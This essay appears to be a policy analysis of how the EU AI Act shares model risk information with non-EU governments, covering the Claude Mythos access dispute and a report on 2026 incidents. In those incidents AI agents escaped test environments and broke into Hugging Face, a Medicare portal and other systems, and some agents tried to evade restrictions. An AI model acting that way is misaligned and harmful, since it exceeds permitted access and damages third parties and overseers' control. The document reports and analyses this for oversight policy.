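In an emergency, Kenya's best hope of a warning is Article 78(4), under which confidentiality does not affect the rights or obligations of the Commission and member states to exchange information and disseminate warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". Suppose the AI Office learns that criminals are using a model to disable a common make of hospital scanner. It could warn Kenya to disconnect those scanners without sharing any of the model report. But the paragraph only preserves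 rights and obligations that come from elsewhere, and "cross-border" may refer mainly to borders within the EU. Unlike the emergency duty in the 2001 draft articles, it does not oblige anyone to warn Kenya.

The Act gives the EU's own members much more information than it gives other states. If a national authority finds that an AI system breaks the rules and the problem extends beyond its territory, Article 79 requires it to inform the Commission and the other member states without undue delay. If the authority then restricts the system, it must send them the available details, including the system's origin, its supply chain and the risk. Article 82 requires member states to share similar information immediately about a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may also come to receive these alerts through their own agreement with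 the EU, since the Act is labelled "Text with EEA relevance". The alerts are a compulsory form of notification between states, but they are not prior notification, because they concern finished AI systems, usually ones already on sale.

Article 85 also lets any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a national market surveillance authority. It does not require them to be based in Europe, so a bank in Nairobi could complain. The authority must take the complaint into account, although it would have to pass a complaint about a model to the Commission, which supervises models. The procedure is a little like an affected state's right to ask for a reassessment under the 2001 draft articles, but the bank can't demand documented reasons or consultations.

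A journalist living in Brussels could ask the Commission for the model report under the EU's 2001 regulation on public access to documents. The Commission can withhold the report to protect commercial interests, and must withhold it if disclosure would undermine public security, so the journalist would probably get very little.

### Sharing with regulators abroad

Article 78(5) is the only paragraph that expressly deals with sharing confidential information with other countries. It lets the Commission and member states exchange such information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the Union, if the exchange is necessary and follows the relevant international and trade agreements. The two sides must also have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. A state that meets these conditions still can't insist on receiving anything,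 because the Commission and member states "may" share information but don't have to.

The word "regulatory" could also be an obstacle. A country without an AI regulator might want its health ministry or computer emergency team to receive the file, but it would have to persuade Brussels that this body counts as regulatory. Poor countries seem the most likely to fail at this, and they may also have the fewest engineers to find out about a model by other means.

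The EU's partnerships on AI safety include, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, digital partnerships with Canada, South Korea and Singapore, and a Trade and Technology Council with India. The institute says the bilateral partnerships cover safety, mutual recognition and standards. Officials can compare testing methods without giving each other a company's documents, so such a partnership does not by itself satisfy Article 78(5). It is unclear whether any of them includes confidentiality terms that would cover reports on general-purpose models. A Canadian official who wanted the Seattle company's model report would first need to establish that such terms exist.

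Medicines regulation suggests that such terms are possible but slow to negotiate. The EU and the US Food and Drug Administration have had confidentiality arrangements since 2003, but the American agency did not agree to share full inspection reports, including trade secrets, with EU regulators until 2017, even though both were large authorities with long experience of handling company secrets. An AI arrangement could borrow their wording and go faster, but Kenya would start with much less to offer in return.

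### Whether the secrecy is justified

The European Commission's *Recital 167* reproduces the legislators' explanation that confidentiality is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between European and national authorities, while protecting trade secrets, investigations and security. Confidentiality also encourages companies to be candid. If a provider expects its model report to reach 50 foreign ministries, its lawyers will write the report, and the AI Office will learn less from it. This matters especially because the Office relies on providers for much of its evidence.

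Some of the findings are dangerous to share. A model report may describe how testers got past the safeguards or which software flaws the model discovered, and each extra recipient gives criminals another chance to steal it. Secrecy can also protect the affected state. If an attacker used a model to rob a Kenyan bank, Kenya would not want a description of the bank's weaknesses circulating among foreign governments.

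Gauci, a practising lawyer in Malta, criticises the Act in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, arguing that companies can use claims of trade secrecy to obstruct regulators and that the Act fails to distinguish publishing information from disclosing it confidentially to an authority. Gauci relies on a February 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice about a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain an automated decision. The court held that the company could not settle the matter by invoking trade secrets, and that an authority or court had to balance the competing interests. Gauci wants secure facilities where experts can examine sensitive material, and a 30-day deadline for companies to substantiate their secrecy claims.

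This seems overstated as an account of the Commission's position, at least for general-purpose models, because the Commission can demand documents and fine providers that refuse. But the distinction between publication and confidential disclosure matters a great deal for foreign governments. The arguments for secrecy are strong reasons not to send the whole model report to 190 governments, but weak reasons not to send a one-page warning to the health ministry of a country whose hospitals are exposed. The 2001 draft articles would require at least a general description of the risk, but the AI Act has no such fallback. If the file is confidential and there is no arrangement under Article 78(5), the Act does not entitle Kenya even to a redacted version.

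### What anyone can read

Every government will be able to read the list of models with systemic risk once the Commission publishes it, but the list will probably not give much advance notice. A company's plan to train an unannounced model is confidential business information, so Kenya would more likely see the model on the list after its launch.

The provider writes the public summary of training content using a template from the AI Office, which asks for the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most material. The summary is mostly useful to copyright holders. A health ministry might learn from it that a developer had used a large collection of biology papers, but not whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

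Signatories to the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a model report should describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. Signatories can remove anything whose publication would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A government in Nairobi could learn from such a summary that a model is unusually capable at cyberattacks and that the developer blocks certain requests. But the signatory makes the first judgment about what is necessary, and developers that have not signed the chapter do not have to publish summaries under it.

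Kenya's software industry could be another source. A Nairobi firm developing a product for Europe could ask model providers for the documentation they must give to firms building on their models. The government could then ask the firm what it had learned, subject to any confidentiality terms the firm had accepted. A firm that sells only in Kenya probably could not request the documentation, because the Act defines a provider of AI systems by reference to the EU market.

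Once the delayed rules apply, the Act will require providers of most high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to register them in an EU database before sale. Most of the database will be public, so it will give advance notice of many of these systems, but police, migration and border-control systems will go into a restricted section. The database will not include general-purpose models.

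### Who receives each item

| Information | Who receives it under the Act or Code | What a government outside the EU can get |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk condition | The Commission | The notice only through an Article 78(5) arrangement |
| List of models with systemic risk | Everyone, once the Commission publishes it | The whole list |
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | A copy only through an Article 78(5) arrangement |
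| Documentation for firms building on the model | Firms developing AI systems for the EU market | Whatever such a firm may lawfully pass on |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | The whole summary |
| Safety framework and model report | The AI Office, from signatories to the Code's safety chapter | A public summary where the Code requires one; the full text only through an Article 78(5) arrangement |
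| Serious incident report | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A warning if an authority chooses to send one; the report only through an Article 78(5) arrangement |
| Answers to Commission demands and results of its evaluations | The Commission | Confidential parts only through an Article 78(5) arrangement |
| Alerts between member states about dangerous AI systems | The Commission and the other member states | A warning if an authority chooses to send one |

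## Claude Mythos: a model held back from the European market

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, had built Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding ways into computer systems. Most European officials could read about it but could not test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access only in September, more than two years after the AI Act became law.

### April and May: selected partners only

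Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. Anyone who finds such a flaw can get it repaired or use it to break in, so Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

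The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, also tested the model. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model continued a trend of improvement on short hacking puzzles and did significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks.

EU officials had much less information. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that of the eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico spoke to, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company.

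OpenAI, a rival developer, was more forthcoming and in May offered the Commission access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic to*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed the offer and named ENISA, the AI Office and a Commission department as possible recipients. He said that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos but could not yet speculate about access. He avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested it.

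Politico asked how the Commission would keep such a model out of the wrong hands, and Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. Anthropic had reason to care about the answer, because each new user of a hacking model adds an account that someone could steal.

### June: an offer and an export order

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos at the end of May, after officials met the company in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, and the Commission confirmed the offer that day. The two sides still had to agree on terms. According to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), a sensitive question was what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return.

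This was probably a practical problem as well as a political one. If ENISA used Mythos to scan the code of an EU border database, the code would have to pass through servers that Anthropic or an American cloud company controlled. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November, says the company keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default.

On 9 June Anthropic released two models. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards for general use. Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners, lacked some of these safeguards.

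Anthropic had to withdraw both models three days later. The US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

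Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It did not think this justified a recall, because the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

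The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported a week later that Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos still had access to it but that ENISA had lost out. ENISA may have lost only the prospect of access, since the terms were still being negotiated and there seems to be no report that it had started testing.

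The US government then relaxed the order in stages. It first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations, as Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported on 27 June. Three days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that users worldwide would regain access to Fable 5 from 1 July. Foreign institutions had to wait longer for Mythos.

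### September: access to one version

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said Anthropic and the EU had argued for months over the type and scope of access, and that the American restrictions had complicated the talks. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship.

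By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and Regnier said that ENISA would not get it. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that the UK institute had not received it either.

| Model | Who could use it | UK institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Tested it in April | Received an offer in late May |
| Fable 5 (June) | The general public, except from 12 to 30 June | Tested its safeguards before launch | No special access reported |
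| Mythos 5 (June) | Vetted organisations, with a US order restricting foreign access from 12 June | No access reported | Testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | US organisations at first | Reportedly no access in September | No access in September |

It is not yet clear what ENISA has learned. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take* (2026) described the agency's annual assessment in November. ENISA kept the EU's cyber threat level at "substantial", but the rating covered the two years to July and did not account for AI, whose impact the agency was still evaluating.

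### Whether Mythos was on the EU market

The EU's weak position has three obvious explanations: Mythos was not on general sale there, the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for models, and the United States controlled exports. Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who helped draft the Act, gave the first explanation. She told Politico in April that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the market, and that a release would bring binding obligations.

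This is not certain, because any commercial supply for use in the EU can count and the Act sets no minimum number of customers. Partners could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own programming interface or three cloud services. The price was $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic gave out credits to cover much of this, but free supply counts too.

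The location of the customers matters more than their number. In April all the named partners were American. Some of their engineers may have used the model from offices in Dublin or Munich, which might have been enough for the European rules to apply. But Anthropic may have excluded European use in its contracts.

This changed in June, when Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, lists seven EU members among their countries: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. If one of the new partners were a hospital software company in Toulouse, Anthropic would have been supplying the model for use in France as part of its business once the company had met Anthropic's security requirements and begun scanning its code with Mythos.

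Anthropic's partners were using Mythos to secure software that people already depended on. That would weaken an argument that the model fell under the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market, even though Anthropic had called it a "gated research preview". Caroli's view therefore fits the situation in April better than the one in June. The Commission said in April that it was examining the implications under EU law, and it does not seem to have published a conclusion.

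The question became much less important once Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale to Europeans. Anthropic describes the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, and Fortune's account suggests the same of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It would be hard to argue that the Act covers such a model with its safeguards on but stops covering it when the developer removes some of them. Anthropic also widened access to Mythos 5 in August, when *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* said that customers on its Enterprise plans could now use it to scan their code. The lack of a sale is therefore largely no longer an obstacle to applying the Act, although a developer could recreate that obstacle by keeping its next model out of Europe.

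Mondaq pointed out that staged access, vetted users and monitoring for misuse are the kind of precautions that guidance on systemic risk recommends. But because the reporting duty depends on sale, a developer that holds back a dangerous model as a precaution may also postpone the date on which it owes the AI Office a full report.

### What the Code gave the AI Office

Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, and the AI Office was in regular contact with the company on that basis. In April the Commission did not answer questions about whether these talks covered Mythos or whether the Office had access to the model.

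Going by the Code's timetable, the Office should have had Anthropic's general safety framework, because Anthropic already sold other Claude models in Europe. If Anthropic expected Mythos to pass the compute threshold and planned to sell it in the EU, the Office should also have received a notice under Article 52. Officials would not have learned much from either document about what Mythos could do to a European bank.

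The model report would have been more useful, but a signatory has to submit it only when the model goes on the market. If Anthropic took Caroli's view, it did not have to submit one for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and with the Code's extra 15 business days it could have submitted the full report as late as 30 June. The US lifted its export controls that day, so Anthropic could have met the deadline and still left the Office without the full report throughout the June dispute.

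The Office may have received more than this informally. But the reports the Code requires are documents, and European officials wanted to run the model themselves. Good documents were already public in April: Anthropic's system card, which is a detailed account of the model's tests and safety results, and AISI's own findings. A ministry in Nairobi could read both as soon as the Commission could. With access to the model, ENISA could also try it on the software European hospitals use and find out which flaws were most urgent.

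### The powers that came in August

The Commission could not compel Anthropic to do anything under the Act's rules for models until 2 August, when its enforcement powers began. This is the only one of the three obstacles that has gone completely.

There is little evidence that the powers secured ENISA's access, although it came less than six weeks after they began. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement". Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began, and OpenAI had made its own even earlier. The prospect of fines may have helped to settle the terms, but companies had already shown that they would negotiate without it.

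Article 92 also gives the Commission a way to test models without the developer's invitation. Anthropic had offered ENISA a place in a programme for defenders on negotiated terms, and the access ENISA eventually received did not extend to Mythos 5.1. If the Commission wants to test a later version against the company's wishes, it can now try Article 92, as long as the model is on the EU market.

### American control over exports

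The US government had influence over the EU's access to Mythos even before the June order. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*, a Hungarian report that draws on CNBC, said Anthropic had needed special permission from the US government to share Mythos with the EU, and that Washington generally opposed giving such a powerful model to foreigners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is less explicit, but says the June expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others.

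The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the June order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order would have been a serious problem for the Commission even if it had had full powers. If the Commission had demanded on 13 June that Anthropic let it test Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had to break American law or refuse. It would almost certainly have refused, because its headquarters and most of its senior staff are in the United States.

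The Commission could then have fined Anthropic, at the risk of a trade dispute, or used Article 93 to remove the model from the EU market, but the model was already absent from it. Exclusion is a market regulator's strongest threat, but it is useless when the regulator wants a model that the home state will not let out of the country.

The order may not have covered written reports. Anthropic described the directive as suspending access to two models and mentioned no limit on documents, so the company could presumably have kept sending its test results to the AI Office. In this respect a duty to report is more robust than a right to test, though American export law can also restrict technical data, and a future order might do so.

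The order also affected the safety of people abroad but gave their governments little information. If US officials were right that attackers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, switching the model off worldwide protected people abroad as well as in the United States. The public explanation came from Anthropic, which said it had received only verbal evidence. If Anthropic was right that the danger was slight, foreign customers lost a useful model for more than two weeks, and their governments still had no official evidence to examine.

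Although the US lifted those controls, this obstacle remains. In September tbreak, a technology site that covers the United Arab Emirates, reported that Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and was coordinating with the US government on wider access. Anthropic has since opened applications to more security teams. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October, offers three levels of access starting with Mythos 5.1. By mid-November vetted organisations could also use Mythos 5.2, but nobody has publicly confirmed that ENISA or the UK institute is among them.

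### The UK and governments with no special access

In April the UK faced much the same obstacles as the EU. Mythos was not on general sale in Britain, the country had no law comparable to the AI Act, and the United States could restrict exports to the UK as easily as to the EU. AISI still tested the model, by agreement with Anthropic, so the three obstacles can't fully explain why the EU had to wait.

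The Decoder attributes the difference mainly to technical capacity. AISI had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and permission to pay above standard government rates. It had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The AI Office had a safety unit and more than 125 staff in total, but as recently as autumn 2025 it had unfilled leadership posts and could not easily match private-sector salaries.

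This explanation is plausible because a developer gets something in return for giving AISI access. Anthropic said that AISI was among the testers who tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The institute could also follow Mythos as it changed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that in May a newer version completed all of the institute's attack simulations. But expertise may not be the whole explanation, since the UK is also a close intelligence ally of the United States, and Washington may have been readier to approve its access.

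A voluntary agreement gives the UK little protection if the company or the US government changes its mind. If the report about Mythos 5.1 is correct, AISI did not get access to the newest version despite its skills and record, and had no equivalent of Article 92 to rely on.

Most governments have neither a law like the AI Act nor an institute like AISI. The 15 countries that the Financial Times named in June include India, Japan and South Korea, but none in Africa or Latin America. Even in those 15, the new partners were organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and may not have told their governments anything.

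People in the remaining countries still received some protection. Anthropic said in June that its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and some of those partners maintain software used worldwide. When Cisco fixes a flaw in a router, a Kenyan bank with the same router can install the fix, even if nobody in the Kenyan government knows about Mythos.

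But the bank, or the contractor that runs its systems, has to install the repair promptly. According to Help Net Security, 45% of the IT service providers that ENISA surveyed needed over three months to install urgent repairs on their most important systems, and providers in poorer countries may well be slower. A warning about which repairs were urgent would help, but neither Anthropic nor the EU had any evident duty to send Kenya one.

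Another European law may supply part of that warning. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products sold in the EU, has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to Help Net Security, reported vulnerabilities are added to the European Vulnerability Database once a fix or other mitigation exists, if the manufacturer agrees. Officials in Nairobi could consult that database, but the reporting duty would not cover a flaw that Mythos had found and no attacker had yet used.

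## The 2026 agent break-ins: what Brussels and Australia were told

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by searching the web and running programs. In September the public learned that an OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government website. The European Commission, which can rely on the AI Act, heard about the July cases before the companies published them. Australia has no comparable law, and its government heard about the break-in to its website almost three months late.

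### July: two briefings for the Commission

During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said that an autonomous agent had carried it out, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

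Two days later, Commission spokesman Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission. According to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, he said collaboration with the company was good but would not describe what the two sides had told each other.

Anthropic then checked its own records, apparently because of the Hugging Face attack. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the company reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic published these findings on 30 July. The next day, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express.

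The officials did not say how long before. Hugging Face had announced its breach on 16 July, so in OpenAI's case they probably meant before OpenAI's own statement five days later. That would have given the Commission a few days' advance notice at most, and perhaps only hours. Anthropic's review seems to have begun after 16 July, so the Commission probably had less than two weeks' notice in that case.

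It is also unclear whether the companies thought they were obeying the Act. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* called the briefings voluntary. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September, treated OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face as a report to the AI Office under the Act. On 30 July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) pointed out that the duty to report already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. A company that said nothing in July would therefore have faced no immediate penalty.

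### September: an email to a public mailbox

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request.

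By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of past training and test runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after discovering it.

The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on the afternoon of 11 September. By 15 September they had confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and taken the portal offline. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were not told until 19 September, so the government took nine days to inform its own offices.

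Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach in New York on 23 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that he also called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice validating and investigating the facts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays a later account, in which the company said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed report at the end of its investigation. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

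The wait did not produce a complete account, although a company has some reason to check its facts before it alarms a government. According to the email of 10 September, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys). In its apology of 29 September, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*. The first email was incomplete either way, but the two statements may not conflict, because the apology also covered other Australian bodies, including a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department of Victoria.

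For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew how an intruder could get into a government server, but the people who could fix the flaw did not know about it. They took the portal offline within about four days of reading the email. A notification treaty promises to get such warnings sooner to the people who can act on them.

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia as the owner of a faulty server, so its email was closer to an ordinary report of a software flaw than to a notice between a developer and a state. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. The Commission, by contrast, had the AI Office, whose staff were already in regular contact with developers. The 1986 nuclear convention addresses this problem by having each state name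 a contact point. A good contact point might have saved Australia most of the nine days, but not the 29.

### The dates side by side

Two other OpenAI cases in the table, involving a German wiki and the software registry RubyGems, are a harder test of the European duty than the July break-ins.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Notice to the Commission | Notice to Australia | Publication |
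|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | By 21 July | Before OpenAI's own statement, officials say; confirmed on 23 July | None known | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Before the late-July review | By 30 July | Before publication, officials say | None known | 30 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 11 May to 2 July | Weeks before 5 September | Disputed | None known | Late August by researchers, 5 September by OpenAI |
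| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Not known | No formal report by 18 September | None known | 11 September by researchers |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | None known | 10 September | 23 September by Albanese |

Nothing public suggests that the Commission knew about the Medicare break-in before Australia did. OpenAI could have told the Commission, since the company recorded the incident ten days after the Commission's enforcement powers began and was in contact with Brussels about Hugging Face. The Commission also doesn't seem to have warned any other government about the incidents it did know of.

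OpenAI probably did not owe Brussels a report about the Medicare incident. The portal held aggregate statistics, and the company and the Australian government both said they had found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. That falls well short of the harms on the Act's list. If the Commission had received a report, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 would have allowed it to warn Canberra but not required it to.

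### Whether the law explains the earlier notice

Brussels heard early and Canberra heard late, but these dates cannot show that this was because Brussels has a law and Canberra does not. They cover only two companies and a few months, and the incidents were too different for a fair comparison.

The most important difference is publicity. Hugging Face had detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI spoke, so OpenAI could expect regulators to ask about it within days. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the Medicare break-in, so the company could take its time. The Hugging Face attack was also much more serious. A company might well brief a regulator about a large public scandal sooner than it would report a small secret one, whether or not the law required it to.

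Anthropic's case fits the legal explanation better, because no victim had gone public and the company still told the Commission before publishing. But Anthropic had already decided to examine its records and was about to publish what it found, and many companies brief important governments shortly before bad news comes out.

A better test would be an incident that the Act might cover and that was not yet a scandal when OpenAI had to decide what to do. The wiki and RubyGems incidents come closer, and the Commission's record on them looks much less impressive.

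### The German wiki and RubyGems

Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a dormant German site for software developers, as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported the findings of four cybersecurity experts, who counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Some agents also tried to get around their restrictions and to exploit security flaws in the site.

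OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The company's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to Reuters, as cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. On 7 September Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when. The Act requires a report "without undue delay". Until the date is public, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can judge whether the company complied.

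Reporters disagree about the subject of that report. The Next Web understood it to concern the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack and not the wiki. Regnier's words, as ABC Color quotes them, could explain the confusion. He said that the Commission was fully aware of the wiki incident, and then that it had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. He seems to have meant a report on the wiki, but he did not say so explicitly. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing the subject and date of each report, which would reveal no trade secrets.

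The case of RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download Ruby code, is clearer. On 11 September, independent security researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and it could not confirm the claim about security flaws. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting its duty to report rather narrowly.

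Outsiders brought both cases to light, and the AI Office apparently had no monitoring of its own that caught either one. A duty to report is of little use if the provider has not noticed the incident or does not think it counts. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), experts who advise the Commission told it in October that many incidents may go unreported.

### What counts as a serious incident

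On 8 September, Bas Hennis, who writes for a firm that sells AI training courses, argued in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that OpenAI may not have owed a report on the wiki. This is his interpretation rather than an official view, so it needs checking against the Act's list of harms.

On the published facts, nobody died or fell ill because of the wiki incident, no critical infrastructure failed, and no breach of fundamental rights is apparent. That leaves serious harm to property, and thousands of unwanted edits to a site that hardly anyone used do not obviously qualify. So Hennis seems to be right about the Act's text, provided that OpenAI's report concerned the wiki. The uncertainty is not entirely OpenAI's fault. A year earlier, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) had noted that many of the definition's terms were vague or undefined, and that companies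 had complained about this.

If OpenAI's account of the RubyGems incident is correct, nothing harmful happened. If the researchers are correct, agents tried to attack a registry that programmers around the world rely on. Even then, under the same test, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack unless it succeeded and did serious damage. Regulators would probably still want to hear about a failed attack, because the next one might succeed.

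In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The attack was more damaging than the other OpenAI cases. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took in its systems. But even in this case, lawyers could dispute whether a company's servers and data are "property" and how much damage is "serious".

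The Code of Practice that OpenAI signed is somewhat broader than the Act. Its separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face incident well but the wiki incident poorly. Hennis also points out that the Code refers three times to "near misses", a term the Act never uses. Signatories must consider near misses when identifying systemic risks, and a serious enough one can require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. The AI Office might therefore eventually learn about a failed attack from a revised document, but the Code does not require a separate report.

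*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, as events that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. A reporting duty based on that definition would have covered the Medicare break-in and, if the researchers are right, RubyGems too. It would also produce many trivial reports, which the AI Office would need staff to sort.

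OpenAI had reasons to report the wiki even if it did not have to. Two days before Regnier spoke, the company had publicly promised better disclosure, and a narrow reading of the Act would have looked bad. Reporting also carries little legal risk, because under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the Commission takes the same position on its published form for these reports. But companies can choose not to report incidents below the threshold, so for those incidents Brussels is in much the same position as Canberra.

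### The first information requests

The Commission then used its power under Article 91 to demand information. Sources give different dates, probably because they describe different stages. Mondaq says the AI Office issued its first requests on 29 August. According to ABC Color, Regnier confirmed on 1 September that requests had gone to more than 30 providers. The recipients' names came later, and cash.ch noted in October that the Commission had not previously named any company.

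The number 30 is misleading here because it refers only to the requests about copyright and missing training-data summaries, which Mondaq reports went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq also describes a second set of requests, covering model safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release, but does not give the number of recipients.

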